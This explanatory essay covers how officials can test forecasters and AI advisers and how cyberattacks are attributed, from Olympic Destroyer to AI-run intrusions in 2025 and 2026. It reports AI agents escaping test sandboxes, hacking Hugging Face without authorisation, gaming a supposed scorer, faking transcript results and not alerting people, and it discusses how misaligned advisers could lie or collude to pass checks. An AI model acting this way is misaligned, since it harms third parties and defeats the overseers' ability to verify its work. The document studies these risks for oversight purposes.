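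This calculation assumes that the cases are independent and that the next one resembles them. With an honest adviser, the official can at least look for differences, such as a new country or a longer time limit. A misaligned adviser can make the second assumption false by lying only about a subject that none of the 300 cases covered, such as one country's nuclear forces.

The agency could make lying riskier by hiding which answers it will check. If it checks a random tenth of them, an adviser that lies 30 times has about a 4% chance of escaping detection (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04), while one that lies once has a 90% chance. However, the agency can check only questions whose answers it can find out, and a capable system may recognise which those are.

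### Passing a test without knowing anything

A good calibration score can mislead even when every question resolves, because a forecaster can get one without knowing anything about the subject, as long as she knows how the tester will judge her. In the standard example, she announces the chance of rain each day, and the tester measures her calibration error with the same formula as for the Canadian analysts. *Calibeating* recounts that Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that she can make this error as small as she likes. For any ε > 0, there is a randomised way of forecasting such that, for every possible sequence of rainy and dry days, the probability that her calibration error is below ε approaches 1 as the number of days grows.

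One way to do it is to forecast only in round figures (0%, 10%, 20% and so on). The forecaster keeps track of how often it has rained after each figure. If a figure has been exactly right so far, or she hasn't used it yet, she uses it. Otherwise, 0% must have been too low and 100% too high, so there must be two neighbouring figures, say 30% and 40%, of which the lower has been too low and the higher too high. She picks one of the two at random. Rain improves the record of the 40% forecasts and worsens that of the 30% forecasts, and a dry day does the reverse. If she picks between them with the right probabilities, these effects nearly cancel, and her average error shrinks.

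The forecaster has to randomise her forecasts, and the weather must not depend on which forecast she picks. An opponent who controlled the weather and knew her forecast in advance could make it rain whenever she put the chance of rain below 50% and keep it dry the rest of the time.

Calibration alone does not show whether a forecaster can tell rainy days from dry ones, and Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003 that a forecaster who knows nothing can pass a wide range of harder tests too. Suppose that an expert who knows the true probabilities has at least a 1 − ε chance of passing a test, whatever those probabilities are. Then someone who knows nothing can also have at least a 1 − ε chance of passing, whatever happens, by choosing her forecasts at random in the right way.

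The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and nature. If nature had to reveal its probabilities first, the forecaster could pass by repeating them. The minimax theorem, a basic result in game theory, implies that she can do just as well by committing first to a suitable random strategy. Sandroni's theorem covers tests with a fixed number of forecasts, but Shmaya proved in 2008 that essentially any test of one expert's predictions has the same weakness, even if the test never ends.

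These theorems apply only to tests that a true expert would pass in any possible world, so they do not mean that anyone could have matched the Canadian analysts. "Score below 0.10" is not such a test, because even a perfect expert averages 0.25 on tosses of a fair coin. An official who uses that threshold assumes that the questions are fairly predictable, but not so easy that an ignorant forecaster could meet it.

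Another useful assumption is that the order of events carries no information. Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *A prequential test for exchangeable theories*, used it to build a test that an ignorant forecaster cannot be sure of passing. The assumption may suit repeated draws from an urn, but not a crisis in which each move provokes the next. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, found a test that doesn't need it. However, the expert must supply a complete theory, including what she would have predicted after events that never happened, and the test may take a very long time to expose a fraud.

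### Comparing two advisers

Testing becomes easier if there are two advisers and one of them knows the true probabilities. The tester multiplies together the probabilities that each adviser gave to what happened, then divides one product by the other. *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) proved that a test of this kind can identify the informed adviser to any desired precision in a fixed, finite time. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) spells out the one exception, which is that the test may fail to separate the two if the uninformed adviser's forecasts end up close to the informed one's. In that case, a government would lose little by following either.

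In 2008, Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart proposed a related test called cross-calibration. The tester looks separately at each combination of forecasts, for example all the days on which adviser A gives a 70% chance of rain and adviser B gives 20%. It cannot rain on both 70% and 20% of those days, so at least one adviser must be wrong. An adviser who knows the true probabilities passes no matter what the others forecast.

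Both tests work only if the advisers' forecasts sometimes differ. If two advisers collude and always give the same forecast, the ratio of their products stays at 1, and cross-calibration becomes the ordinary calibration test, which the ignorant forecaster can pass.

The theorems concern a charlatan who knows nothing, but a misaligned adviser may know a great deal. It can pass all these tests by answering honestly, then lie on a later question. An honest rival will expose the lie only if the outcome of that question becomes known.

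### Consistency checks

The answers to some questions will not be known in time to be useful, but an official can still check whether an adviser's forecasts are consistent with each other. If the adviser puts the chance of an attack this year at 30% and the chance of no attack at 60%, the two add up to only 90%. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) measures such errors by the profit a trader could make from them. In this example, she could pay 30 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if there is an attack and 60 cents for one that pays a dollar if there is not. She would spend 90 cents and collect a dollar in either case, for a profit of 10 cents.

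The paper compared many language-model forecasters and found that the more consistent ones tended to have better Brier scores once the questions resolved. Consistency is therefore some evidence that an honest system is skilled, but only weak evidence that a particular answer is right. An adviser who gives a 2% chance of an attack and a 98% chance of none is perfectly consistent, even if the evidence supports a 40% chance of an attack. The paper also describes a program, ArbitrageForecaster, that adjusts a set of forecasts to make them more consistent. A misaligned adviser could make a set of deliberately misleading forecasts consistent in the same way.

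The checks are more useful if they connect a question that will not resolve with one that soon will. Suppose that the adviser privately believes there is a 40% chance that a state is planning an attack but reports 2%. It also says that the state will call up reservists this month with a probability of 90% if it is planning an attack and 5% if it is not. To be consistent, it must put the chance of a call-up at

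0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05 ≈ 7%

The honest figure of 40% would give an answer of 39%. A call-up would therefore count against the adviser within weeks. The adviser could avoid this by lying about the 90% as well, but an expert on that state's army might notice.

### Reciprocal scoring

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting another skilled panel's answer. Suppose a government wants to know how much sanctions would reduce the chance of an invasion, an effect nobody will ever observe. It asks two panels that cannot communicate, and pays each member of the first according to how close her answer is to the second panel's median. If she expects the second panel to reason carefully towards the truth, her best strategy is to do the same.

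Ezra Karger, Joshua Monrad, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock proposed the method in 2021. They tested it on questions whose answers later became known, and forecasters rewarded in this way were about as accurate as those rewarded for being right. They then used it to estimate how many lives various COVID-19 policies would save.

The method fails when both panels share a mistake. In October 2002, an American analyst predicting what the other agencies would say Iraq's aluminium tubes were for would have scored best by answering "centrifuges". The Energy Department's specialists, who rightly disagreed, would have lost points. Forecasts about AI itself may have a similar problem, since two panels of top forecasters would have predicted each other well while making the same mistake. According to Astral Codex Ten, top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, and in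 the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, that year.

Advisers who share no mistake can still pass a check that compares their answers if they collude on a number. Copies of one AI system would not need to agree beforehand, since each could predict the others' answer from what it would say itself.

### Peer prediction

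In peer prediction, an adviser reports what she has seen, and her reward depends on how well her report predicts a colleague's. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser set out the method in 2005. Suppose two analysts have separate sources, and the chance of a coming attack is 20%. Each source looks alarming in 80% of cases where an attack is coming and in 20% of cases where none is. An analyst with an alarming source should estimate a 50% chance that her colleague's source is alarming too. If her source is quiet, the chance is about 24%.

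The agency does this arithmetic for her. It treats a report of "alarming" as a 50% forecast that her colleague will report the same, treats "quiet" as a 24% forecast, and gives her a Brier score. If her colleague is honest, her expected scores are:

| Her source | She reports "alarming" | She reports "quiet" |
|---|---|---|
| Alarming | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Quiet | 0.25 | 0.18 |

Lower scores are better, so an analyst does best by reporting honestly in both cases, and the agency never needs to learn whether an attack was coming. But the agency does need to know the probabilities in the example, and the other analyst has to tell the truth. If both analysts always report "quiet", each scores about 0.06 every time, which is better than the 0.20 they would average by being honest.

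In 2014, Xi Alice Gao, Andrew Mao, Yiling Chen and Ryan Adams ran an online experiment in which participants repeatedly played a peer prediction game, which paid them according to how their reports compared with other players' reports. Many soon settled on uninformative reports that matched, whereas most players told the truth when their pay did not depend on peer prediction.

A test with language models went better. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Tianyi Qiu, Micah Carroll and Cameron Allen (2026) rewarded a model for answers that helped predict other models' answers. This restored most of the truthfulness the model had lost in earlier training designed to make it deceptive, even when a far smaller model calculated the reward. The result is promising for cases where one adviser is deceptive and the others are honest. But if every adviser is a copy of the same misaligned system,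 they could all report "quiet" and earn the best scores available.

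## Attributing the cyberattack on the 2018 Winter Olympics

Governments can seldom check whether an attribution was right, because they rarely learn for certain who carried out an attack. Analysts work from the traces the attacker left, some of which may be false. In February 2018, a cyberattack disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, and researchers found traces that seemed to implicate China, North Korea and Russia. More than two and a half years later, the United States charged six Russian officers.

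### How, what and who

Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, divide attribution into three levels. At the tactical level, analysts ask how the attack happened: how the intruders got in and what their software did. At the operational level, they ask what kind of operation it was. They combine the technical findings with other information, such as the preparation it required and the political setting, and compare several hypotheses. At the strategic level, they ask who was responsible and why. (If an AI agent carried out the attack, even its operator may not have intended it.)

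Uncertainty tends to grow from one level to the next. An engineer can read a program's code to find out how it erases files, and a second engineer can repeat the work. But code rarely shows a motive, so analysts who name a culprit have to rely more on assumptions and judgement.

The analysts whom Rid and Buchanan consulted all distrusted step-by-step checklists, because every case is different. Rid and Buchanan instead want senior officials to question the findings and, when the stakes are high enough, to have another team repeat the investigation. They warn that analysts may find what they expect. In their hypothetical example, Saudi investigators discover that local Shia activists carried out an attack and assume, without enough evidence, that Iran directed them.

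### What each kind of evidence is worth

The table lists the main kinds of evidence. Its ratings for working hours and language follow Rid and Buchanan, who describe both as easy to fake. The other ratings are rough inferences from their examples.

| Evidence | Cost of forging it | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Code that resembles earlier malware | Low if the code is public, high if only its authors have it | Anyone with the file |
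| Servers, domains and accounts | Moderate | Mainly hosting companies and police |
| Habits, such as working hours and language | Low | Anyone with the logs or files |
| Motive | Nothing to forge, but an attacker can exploit someone else's quarrel | Anyone, though only as a matter of judgement |
| Intercepts and informants | High | The agency that collected them |

Code is strong evidence of who was behind an attack when few people could have had it. Researchers linked the spying program Duqu to Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, because Duqu's makers had evidently worked from Stuxnet's unpublished source code. Habits are weaker evidence because anyone could imitate them. US prosecutors noted, for example, that a group of Chinese hackers switched off their servers at lunchtime, at night and at weekends, Shanghai time.

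Secret intelligence can fill gaps in technical evidence. After intruders broke into US military and research networks in the late 1990s, investigators combined the digital traces with intercepts, informants' reports and overhead images of suspect buildings, which they checked for new communications equipment. Rid and Buchanan report that these sources allowed the investigators to attribute the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

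The evidence that is hardest for an attacker to forge is also the hardest for the public to check. An attacker cannot plant a false intercept without knowing which conversations an agency is monitoring, so secret intelligence helps an honest adviser see through a false flag. But it gives outsiders no protection against a misaligned adviser, because an agency that wanted to mislead the public could misdescribe what it had heard.

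### The attack

The attack on February 9, 2018, shut down display monitors and Wi-Fi and took the Games' website offline, so visitors could not print their tickets. It also disabled the lifts and gates at a nearby ski resort. *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry*, published on Securelist, the research blog of the Russian security company Kaspersky, describes how the malware, known as Olympic Destroyer, stole passwords and used them to copy itself to other computers. It spent an hour wiping files on shared drives, then disabled the computer it was running on.

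The attackers had been inside a resort hotel's network since February 6. They released the malware there from the server that ran the ski lifts, a couple of hours before the opening ceremony. Kaspersky's researchers concluded from the choice of server and the timing that the attackers wanted publicity. This conclusion is at the operational level, and it fits Rid and Buchanan's rule of thumb that saboteurs try to cause damage while spies try to avoid it.

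### Conflicting attributions

Within days, researchers had linked the malware to three countries. Cisco Talos, the research arm of the network company Cisco, reviewed the clues later that month and found none of them decisive.

The security firm Intezer drew the connection to China. It found that Olympic Destroyer shared 18.5% of its code with a password-stealing tool used by a Chinese group, but that tool was itself derived from Mimikatz, a program anyone can download. Intezer also found a function for generating encryption keys that it had previously seen only in malware from another Chinese group. Cisco Talos thought this might be a genuine mistake by the attackers.

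Olympic Destroyer also spread much like NotPetya, malware that had caused huge losses in 2017 and that several governments blamed on Russia. But both programs used publicly available tools. Microsoft said it had found a particular exploit in Olympic Destroyer, then withdrew the claim. The security firm CrowdStrike had seen a Russian group, Fancy Bear, stealing passwords from sports organisations in late 2017, but its head of intelligence said no evidence connected the group to the attack.

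The clues pointing to North Korea were a file name and a method of wiping large files. Both resembled those in malware that Lazarus, a North Korean group, used in the 2016 theft from Bangladesh's central bank. Researchers had already published descriptions of both features, so another attacker could have copied them.

In *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018), Recorded Future declined to name anyone and suggested that the odd mixture of code might itself indicate a false flag. The company also warned that analysts can measure code similarity as a percentage of bytes, but interpreting it takes expertise. The 18.5% figure was precise but weak evidence of who wrote Olympic Destroyer.

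Many of the researchers studied files from the same public malware database, so one planted clue could have misled them all.

About two weeks after the attack, the Washington Post cited two unnamed US officials in reporting that Russian military spies were responsible. Kaspersky's researchers complained that such articles contain nothing anyone can verify and merely spread rumours.

### The planted fingerprint

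Kaspersky's researchers had meanwhile found what looked like proof against North Korea. Microsoft's programming tools leave a hidden record, called the Rich header, in the programs they build. It lists the tools used and how many components each one produced. The header in Olympic Destroyer's file-wiping component was identical to one in earlier Lazarus malware, and Kaspersky knew of no other file with the same header.

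Other facts made the researchers doubt the match, which they found on February 13. The sister of North Korea's leader attended the opening ceremony, so a North Korean attack on it made little sense. Lazarus usually protected its hidden code with passwords of more than 30 characters, but Olympic Destroyer used "123". The match seemed too good to be true, and the researchers did not name anyone while they checked it.

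Securelist describes the check in a separate article. The program's header indicated that it had been built with Visual Studio 6, an old version of Microsoft's tools. But the program referred to a Windows component that did not exist when that version came out, and it had the kind of start-up code that only the 2010 version produces. When the researchers rebuilt nearly the same program with the 2010 tools, the result had a completely different header. They concluded that the attackers had copied the header from Lazarus.

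They also found a second version of the wiper with a genuine header. According to its timestamp, this version was created almost two hours after the attack on the hotels began and just minutes before the opening ceremony. It lacked the one-hour delay. The attackers seem to have been in a hurry for results and to have forgotten to fake the header, although timestamps can be false too.

A short calculation shows why an exact match can be misleading. Suppose an analyst puts the odds that Lazarus is responsible at 1 to 4. She thinks a Lazarus program would have this header half the time and an unrelated program would have it by accident once in 10,000 cases. The match multiplies her odds by 0.5 ÷ 0.0001 = 5,000:

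1/4 × 5,000 = 1,250, or odds of 1,250 to 1, a probability of 99.9%

Now suppose there is also a 5% chance that another attacker would copy the header. The match then multiplies her odds by only about 0.5 ÷ 0.05 = 10:

1/4 × 10 = 2.5, or odds of 2.5 to 1, a probability of 71%

A rare fingerprint makes a coincidental match unlikely, but it does not rule out copying. An attacker may even prefer to copy a rare one.

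Finding that the header was forged did not show who had forged it. In theory, Lazarus could have planted a flawed copy of its own header to make itself look framed. Kaspersky's researchers thought this unlikely, because an attacker cannot easily predict how skilled the investigators will be, and Lazarus had no obvious motive for the attack. SBS reported that one of the researchers, Vitaly Kamluk, said he was certain the fingerprint was false but did not know who was behind the hack.

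In March 2018, Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* described the attribution as "still an open question". It noted that the attackers had used two internet services previously favoured by Sofacy, another name for Fancy Bear. Anyone with bitcoins could use either service, and the researchers wondered whether someone was trying to frame Sofacy as well.

Kaspersky identified the files it had examined, so any competent specialist with copies could repeat the comparison. An official who hesitated to trust a Russian company in a case with Russian suspects would therefore not need to trust Kaspersky.

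### What the indictment settled

On October 15, 2020, a grand jury in Pittsburgh indicted six officers of Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment of Destructive Malware* (2020) summarises the charges. Two of the men, Yuriy Andrienko and Petr Pliskin, allegedly developed parts of both Olympic Destroyer and NotPetya. Three others allegedly worked on deceptive emails to people and organisations connected with the Games. The department presents the attack as retaliation for the ban on Russian athletes competing under their own flag, which was imposed because of a state-sponsored doping programme.

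If the charges are true, the exact match of the headers was misleading, even though it was the most rigorous clue. The Washington Post's unnamed officials were right, though their claim was the hardest to check. The resemblance to NotPetya also suggested the right culprit, although it was weak evidence at the time. The services associated with Sofacy suggested the right agency but the wrong team, since Western governments have linked Sofacy to a different GRU unit.

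The indictment shows what the US government was prepared to allege in public, and against whom, but it does not prove the allegations. The Justice Department calls the charges "merely accusations", and a grand jury hears only the prosecution's side. A trial is unlikely as long as the men stay in Russia, so defence lawyers will probably never test the evidence. The department's announcement lists what each man allegedly did, but it does not explain how investigators connected the code to him or say who ordered the attack.

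Britain also blamed Russia in an October 19 statement, cited in *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, a case summary from CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre. But the Justice Department thanked Britain's intelligence services for their help, so the two governments may have relied on some of the same evidence. The Washington Post's sources were also American officials. Counting all three accounts as independent would risk the error of circular reporting.

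Kaspersky provided evidence that was probably more independent. Later in 2018, it reported that the Olympic attackers were targeting organisations that protect people against chemical and biological threats, in countries including the Netherlands and Switzerland. US prosecutors allege that in April 2018 the GRU officers targeted investigations into the Novichok poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy. One investigator was the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which is based in the Netherlands. Kaspersky is a Russian company with no obvious reason to help American prosecutors, and it published its finding two years before the charges.

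Together with the motive, this makes Russian responsibility very likely. The case against Andrienko and Pliskin personally depends much more on evidence that outsiders have not seen.

The US government also had a political use for the charges. SC Magazine reported that a senior Justice Department official, announcing them, said they offered "a useful lens" on Russia's recent proposal for a cyber "reset" with the United States. This gives outsiders a reason to want more of the evidence, though it does not make the charges false.

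### Publish the evidence or protect the source?

Rid and Buchanan argue that governments should publish more detail when they attribute attacks. They expect openness to make accusations more credible, improve the attribution by letting others correct and add to it, and help potential victims defend themselves. They contrast a 2012 speech, in which the US defence secretary asserted that the country could locate its attackers, with a 2014 indictment of five Chinese officers that gave details of how they worked.

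The Olympic case supports the second benefit in particular. Because Intezer published its comparison, Cisco Talos could point out that much of the shared code came from a public tool. Nobody could have corrected the officials cited by the Washington Post in the same way, even if they had been wrong.

Governments reply that they can lose a source by publishing what it provided. People whose intercepted call is quoted will stop using that line, and an informant who is exposed may be imprisoned or killed. The agency could then miss the next attack. Attackers who learn how investigators caught them can also avoid repeating their mistakes. Cisco Talos recognised that organisations with intercepts or informants might be the least likely to share what they knew. Protecting sources and methods is a good reason for secrecy, but a government with weak evidence could give the same reason, and an outsider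 would struggle to tell.

*Stateless Attribution*, a 2017 report by the research organisation RAND, proposed a global consortium to make attribution less dependent on governments. Its members would include technical experts, academics and specialists in law and policy, but no governments. The consortium would investigate major attacks with the victims' cooperation and publish its findings for others to examine.

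Such a body could have done most of what Kaspersky did. The company exposed the forgery using its own collection of malware, access to a hotel's server and help from a hosting reseller, none of which required secret intelligence. The International Atomic Energy Agency recognised that the Niger documents were forged as soon as its experts saw them. An independent body can therefore catch errors that an accusing government has missed or does not want to find.

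A consortium would have more trouble naming the culprit. Kaspersky traced the attackers' server from Argentina through a reseller in Bulgaria to a privacy service in Norway. It also traced a related email address to a network in Kazakhstan, where the trail ended. Without intercepts or informants, a consortium might often have to stop at a similar point. Governments could let a few of its members inspect secret evidence and report whether it supports the accusation, but the public would then have to trust those members.

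Egloff observes in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* that states have become better at attribution and that, contrary to conventional wisdom, much of the significant cyber activity has been attributed. But the number of attacks with a named culprit doesn't measure how accurate those attributions are.

### Can language models read the evidence?

Researchers can measure accuracy at the tactical level, where the answers are in the files. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, March 2026) presents a benchmark with 25 security incidents and 229 questions, such as which computer was scanning the network. The researchers took the incidents from platforms that train junior analysts and reworded them to make it harder for models to repeat memorised answers. Each of 11 language models worked as an agent, choosing its own commands and examining the results.

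The best model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, answered an average of 81.7% of the questions in each incident correctly, and GPT-5 answered 80.7%. Claude 4.5 Sonnet got every question right in only 8 of the 25 incidents, and GPT-5 in 5. An incident had about nine questions, so a model with an independent 82% chance of getting each one right would get them all right in about 17% of the incidents (0.82⁹ ≈ 0.17), or about four of the 25. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did better than this partly because its errors came in clusters. A model that fails to extract a suspicious file cannot answer the later questions about it.

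When the two best models failed, they usually gave a confident wrong answer rather than giving up or running out of turns, so an official would often get no warning that the answer was unreliable. On questions about how attackers had hidden their activity, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 answered 74% correctly, while the older GPT-4o answered 51% correctly. The two best models date from 2025, so current models would probably do better.

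Four of the models also sorted security alerts into real attacks and false alarms. GPT-5 was right about 98% of the alerts in one set and 97% in the other. The second score is less impressive because 30 of the 35 alerts in that set were false alarms, so a program that dismissed every alert would have scored 86%. Each of the four models missed one of the five real attacks in that set.

None of this shows that a model can identify an attacker. Jajodia and colleagues deliberately left out questions that required outside knowledge, such as the names of ransomware families. That makes the benchmark a fairer test of how well a model reads evidence, but outside knowledge was essential in the Olympic case, where Kaspersky's researchers had to know when a Windows component first appeared, how Lazarus normally worked and who was attending the ceremony.

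Another benchmark, CTIBench (2024), does ask models to name the group behind an attack described in a security report. Its answer key comes from published attributions, so a high score shows that a model agrees with the security industry, which may be wrong. A test built from the first claims about Olympic Destroyer could have counted "China" as a correct answer.

Researchers could get firmer answers by staging attacks in a laboratory, where they would know who carried out each attack and which clues were false. A system misled by the false clues would be unsafe to rely on. If it recognized them all, that would show that it was skilled, but not that it was honest. In the Olympic case, for example, a misaligned adviser could have truthfully reported that the header matched Lazarus and left out the start-up code.

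## Attributing attacks carried out by AI agents, 2025 and 2026

When an AI model carries out an attack, it can leave evidence that a human hacker would not. The company running the model may have a log of the instructions the model received, the commands it issued and the reasoning it wrote down before acting. Only people allowed to read the log can use it to resolve questions that code and motive leave open. In 2025, Anthropic named a culprit but did not share the log. In 2026, OpenAI found that its own AI agents had broken into another company and let outside investigators read much of the record.

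### The accusation against GTG-1002

In September 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, noticed people using its programming tool Claude Code for espionage. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Its operators persuaded Claude to help by posing as security firm employees testing defences. Over ten days, Anthropic banned the accounts it identified and notified victims and authorities.

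Anthropic describes in detail how the campaign worked. It estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps. It bases this estimate partly on the pace of the activity, which peaked at several operations a second. Claude also made the attackers' work harder, because it often exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work.

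The report contains no comparable evidence for blaming China. It names no victims and gives no internet addresses, account details or code samples that another investigator could compare with earlier Chinese operations. The attackers relied mainly on open-source tools, so their software did little to identify them. In its announcement of the report, Anthropic expressed "high confidence" that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored, but the report itself states this as fact. The CIA's public paper on Iraq similarly dropped the words "We judge".

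Logs of Claude's activity can show what Claude did and how fast, but usually not who employs the people instructing it. Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only how people used Claude. It may have had other evidence, such as payment records or a tip from an intelligence agency, but readers cannot tell. The organisations it notified could compare its account with their own logs, which might confirm the intrusions but probably not who ordered them. Other security companies cannot repeat the analysis, whereas they could with the Olympic Destroyer files.

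None of this suggests that the attribution is wrong. Anthropic may have kept its evidence secret to protect its methods. It also had little reason to invent an embarrassing story in which spies misused its product. But that embarrassment only makes it more believable that the campaign happened, not that a government was behind it, since being fooled by a government's professionals is less embarrassing than being fooled by amateurs.

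### Two companies compare their records

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an intruder had broken into part of its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the intruder as "an autonomous AI agent system". The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked the company whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's own agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. In its technical report, OpenAI explains that it had been testing models on ExploitGym, an evaluation in which a model must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a secret string, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet, but from July 8 they got around this restriction.

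A security alert on July 19 led OpenAI to investigate what looked like a separate problem in its own network. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside account. When OpenAI reported this to Hugging Face, it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the break-in. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) highlights this exchange. While investigating, Hugging Face had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21.

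The shared credentials alone would have been weak evidence, because the agents had found some Hugging Face credentials already exposed on the internet, where another attacker could have found them too. The server name was stronger evidence, but an outsider might have hacked OpenAI's server and attacked from there. OpenAI's records made that very unlikely, because they showed its own agents carrying out the attack. To fake all this evidence, someone would have had to plant matching traces in two companies' systems, whereas the Olympic attackers only had to copy a header into one file.

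OpenAI had little to gain from falsely accusing itself, but it could still have left things out of its admission. Hugging Face's own records made that harder, because Hugging Face could have objected if OpenAI had omitted something it had seen. In late July, Hugging Face published a reconstruction of about 17,600 of the intruder's actions and attributed them to an agent driven by OpenAI models.

Hugging Face could not see what had happened inside OpenAI before the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed several signs that its models were escaping their test environments, which the public knows because OpenAI disclosed it. On June 27, for example, staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it.

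### What the outside investigators could check

OpenAI published its technical report on August 26. It covers events from May to July, the models' training, the security failures and the company's plans to prevent a repeat. The security firm CrowdStrike helped validate the key findings. On the same day, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, published a joint report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) puts OpenAI's report at 37 pages and the joint report at 91.

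Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days of work at OpenAI's offices. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an improvised message board. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and about 5% on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

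The investigators tested whether OpenAI had given them enough transcripts by picking 100 messages from the board at random and looking for the agent that had written each one. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They could trace only 3 of the 15 sampled messages that concerned Hugging Face. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts contained about 30% of the relevant activity.

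OpenAI then supplied a much fuller set of transcripts, and the investigators sampled another 100 messages. They traced 93 to a specific action and six more to a particular agent, but could not identify who wrote the last one. If agents missing from the set had written 4.7% of all the messages, a sample of 100 would have included at most one of those messages about 5% of the time. The result therefore suggests that the transcripts covered the agents behind at least 95% of the messages.

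The test works because the board and the transcripts recorded the same events separately, so a missing transcript can leave messages on the board that match no transcript. It is much better at finding careless omissions than deliberate ones. If a company hid one incriminating transcript out of 1,200, and the agent in it had written an average number of messages, a sample of 100 messages would include one of that agent's only about 8% of the time. A company that supplied both records, as OpenAI did, could also delete the agent's messages from the board. The investigators found no sign of this and describe OpenAI as very forthcoming.

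The agents had also falsified parts of at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, by faking the results of their commands. All the cases that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests and easy to spot, but they could not rule out fakes that were harder to detect. The transcripts are still strong evidence that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, because Hugging Face's logs show the same attack.

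### Why did the agents do it?

The logs give much less evidence of the agents' motives for attacking, meaning the goals that best explain what they did, whether or not they have feelings or desires like a person's. OpenAI concluded that the agents were trying to cheat on the test by finding or stealing the solutions, but Wijk and colleagues thought most of the agents were mainly after information about how the test was scored.

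Their explanation depends on a mistake the agents made. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way, and within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. OpenAI was not running any such check, and an agent could have passed by submitting its flag. Instead, the agents looked for a way to fool the scorer, and they hoped that Hugging Face held records that would show how it worked.

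An agent that downloads records of other models' attempts might be looking for a solution or for clues about the scorer. The action is the same either way, so the investigators relied on what the agents had written. They had an AI system label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack when it was busiest. It found that 97 had expressed interest in the scorer, and 89 in solutions or records of other attempts. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60 agents, and solutions or other agents' records for about 30.

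Wijk and colleagues had no time to check these labels carefully, and they say the two motives are often hard to tell apart. If the AI system put 15 agents in the wrong group, the true split could be 45 each.

OpenAI has some evidence that does not depend on the agents' reasoning. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which (22%) no model has ever solved, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from this unsolved group. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. This is good evidence that impossible tasks led agents to use the board. It also gives modest support to the investigators' view of the motive, since an agent that believes its task has no solution has less reason to steal one.

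The disagreement matters for preventing another attack. If the agents were looking for the answers, a developer could remove much of their reason to attack by keeping the answers out of reach. If they were instead trying to fool the scorer, other tests with automated scoring might provoke the same behaviour.

There is some reason to trust the agents' written reasoning as evidence of their motives. They wrote openly about cheating, and a search found no evidence that they had tried to disguise their reasoning to fool the scorer. According to the investigators, OpenAI also tries not to train models on their reasoning, so the models have had less practice in making it look innocent. But a reason that an agent writes down before acting may not be what caused the action. Many agents also had no clear idea of how the attack would help them and joined in the hope of finding something useful, so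 they may not have had a more specific motive.

The investigators found from the transcripts that agents often recognised the attack as outside their task. This corrected a July report in Fortune (2026) that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was just completing a task. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. In the few cases where agents considered alerting a person, none did. OpenAI's statement that its models had no malicious intent may still be right in the sense that they were not trying to do damage, but many of them knew that nobody had authorised what they were doing.

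Investigators could in principle test an AI agent's motive in a way they could not test a human spy's. They could run the same model again, tell it truthfully that nobody would check how it got the flag, and see whether it still attacked. If the attacks stopped, that would be strong evidence that the agents had been trying to get past the scorer. But Wijk and colleagues had no access to the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, which was a sensible precaution with a dangerous model but prevented the most informative experiment.

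### When an AI reads the logs

Most of the transcripts were too long for a person to read, and many ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The investigators therefore relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the attack. It produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, and they could check only some of it by hand. It overlooked a large amount of data in one early chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

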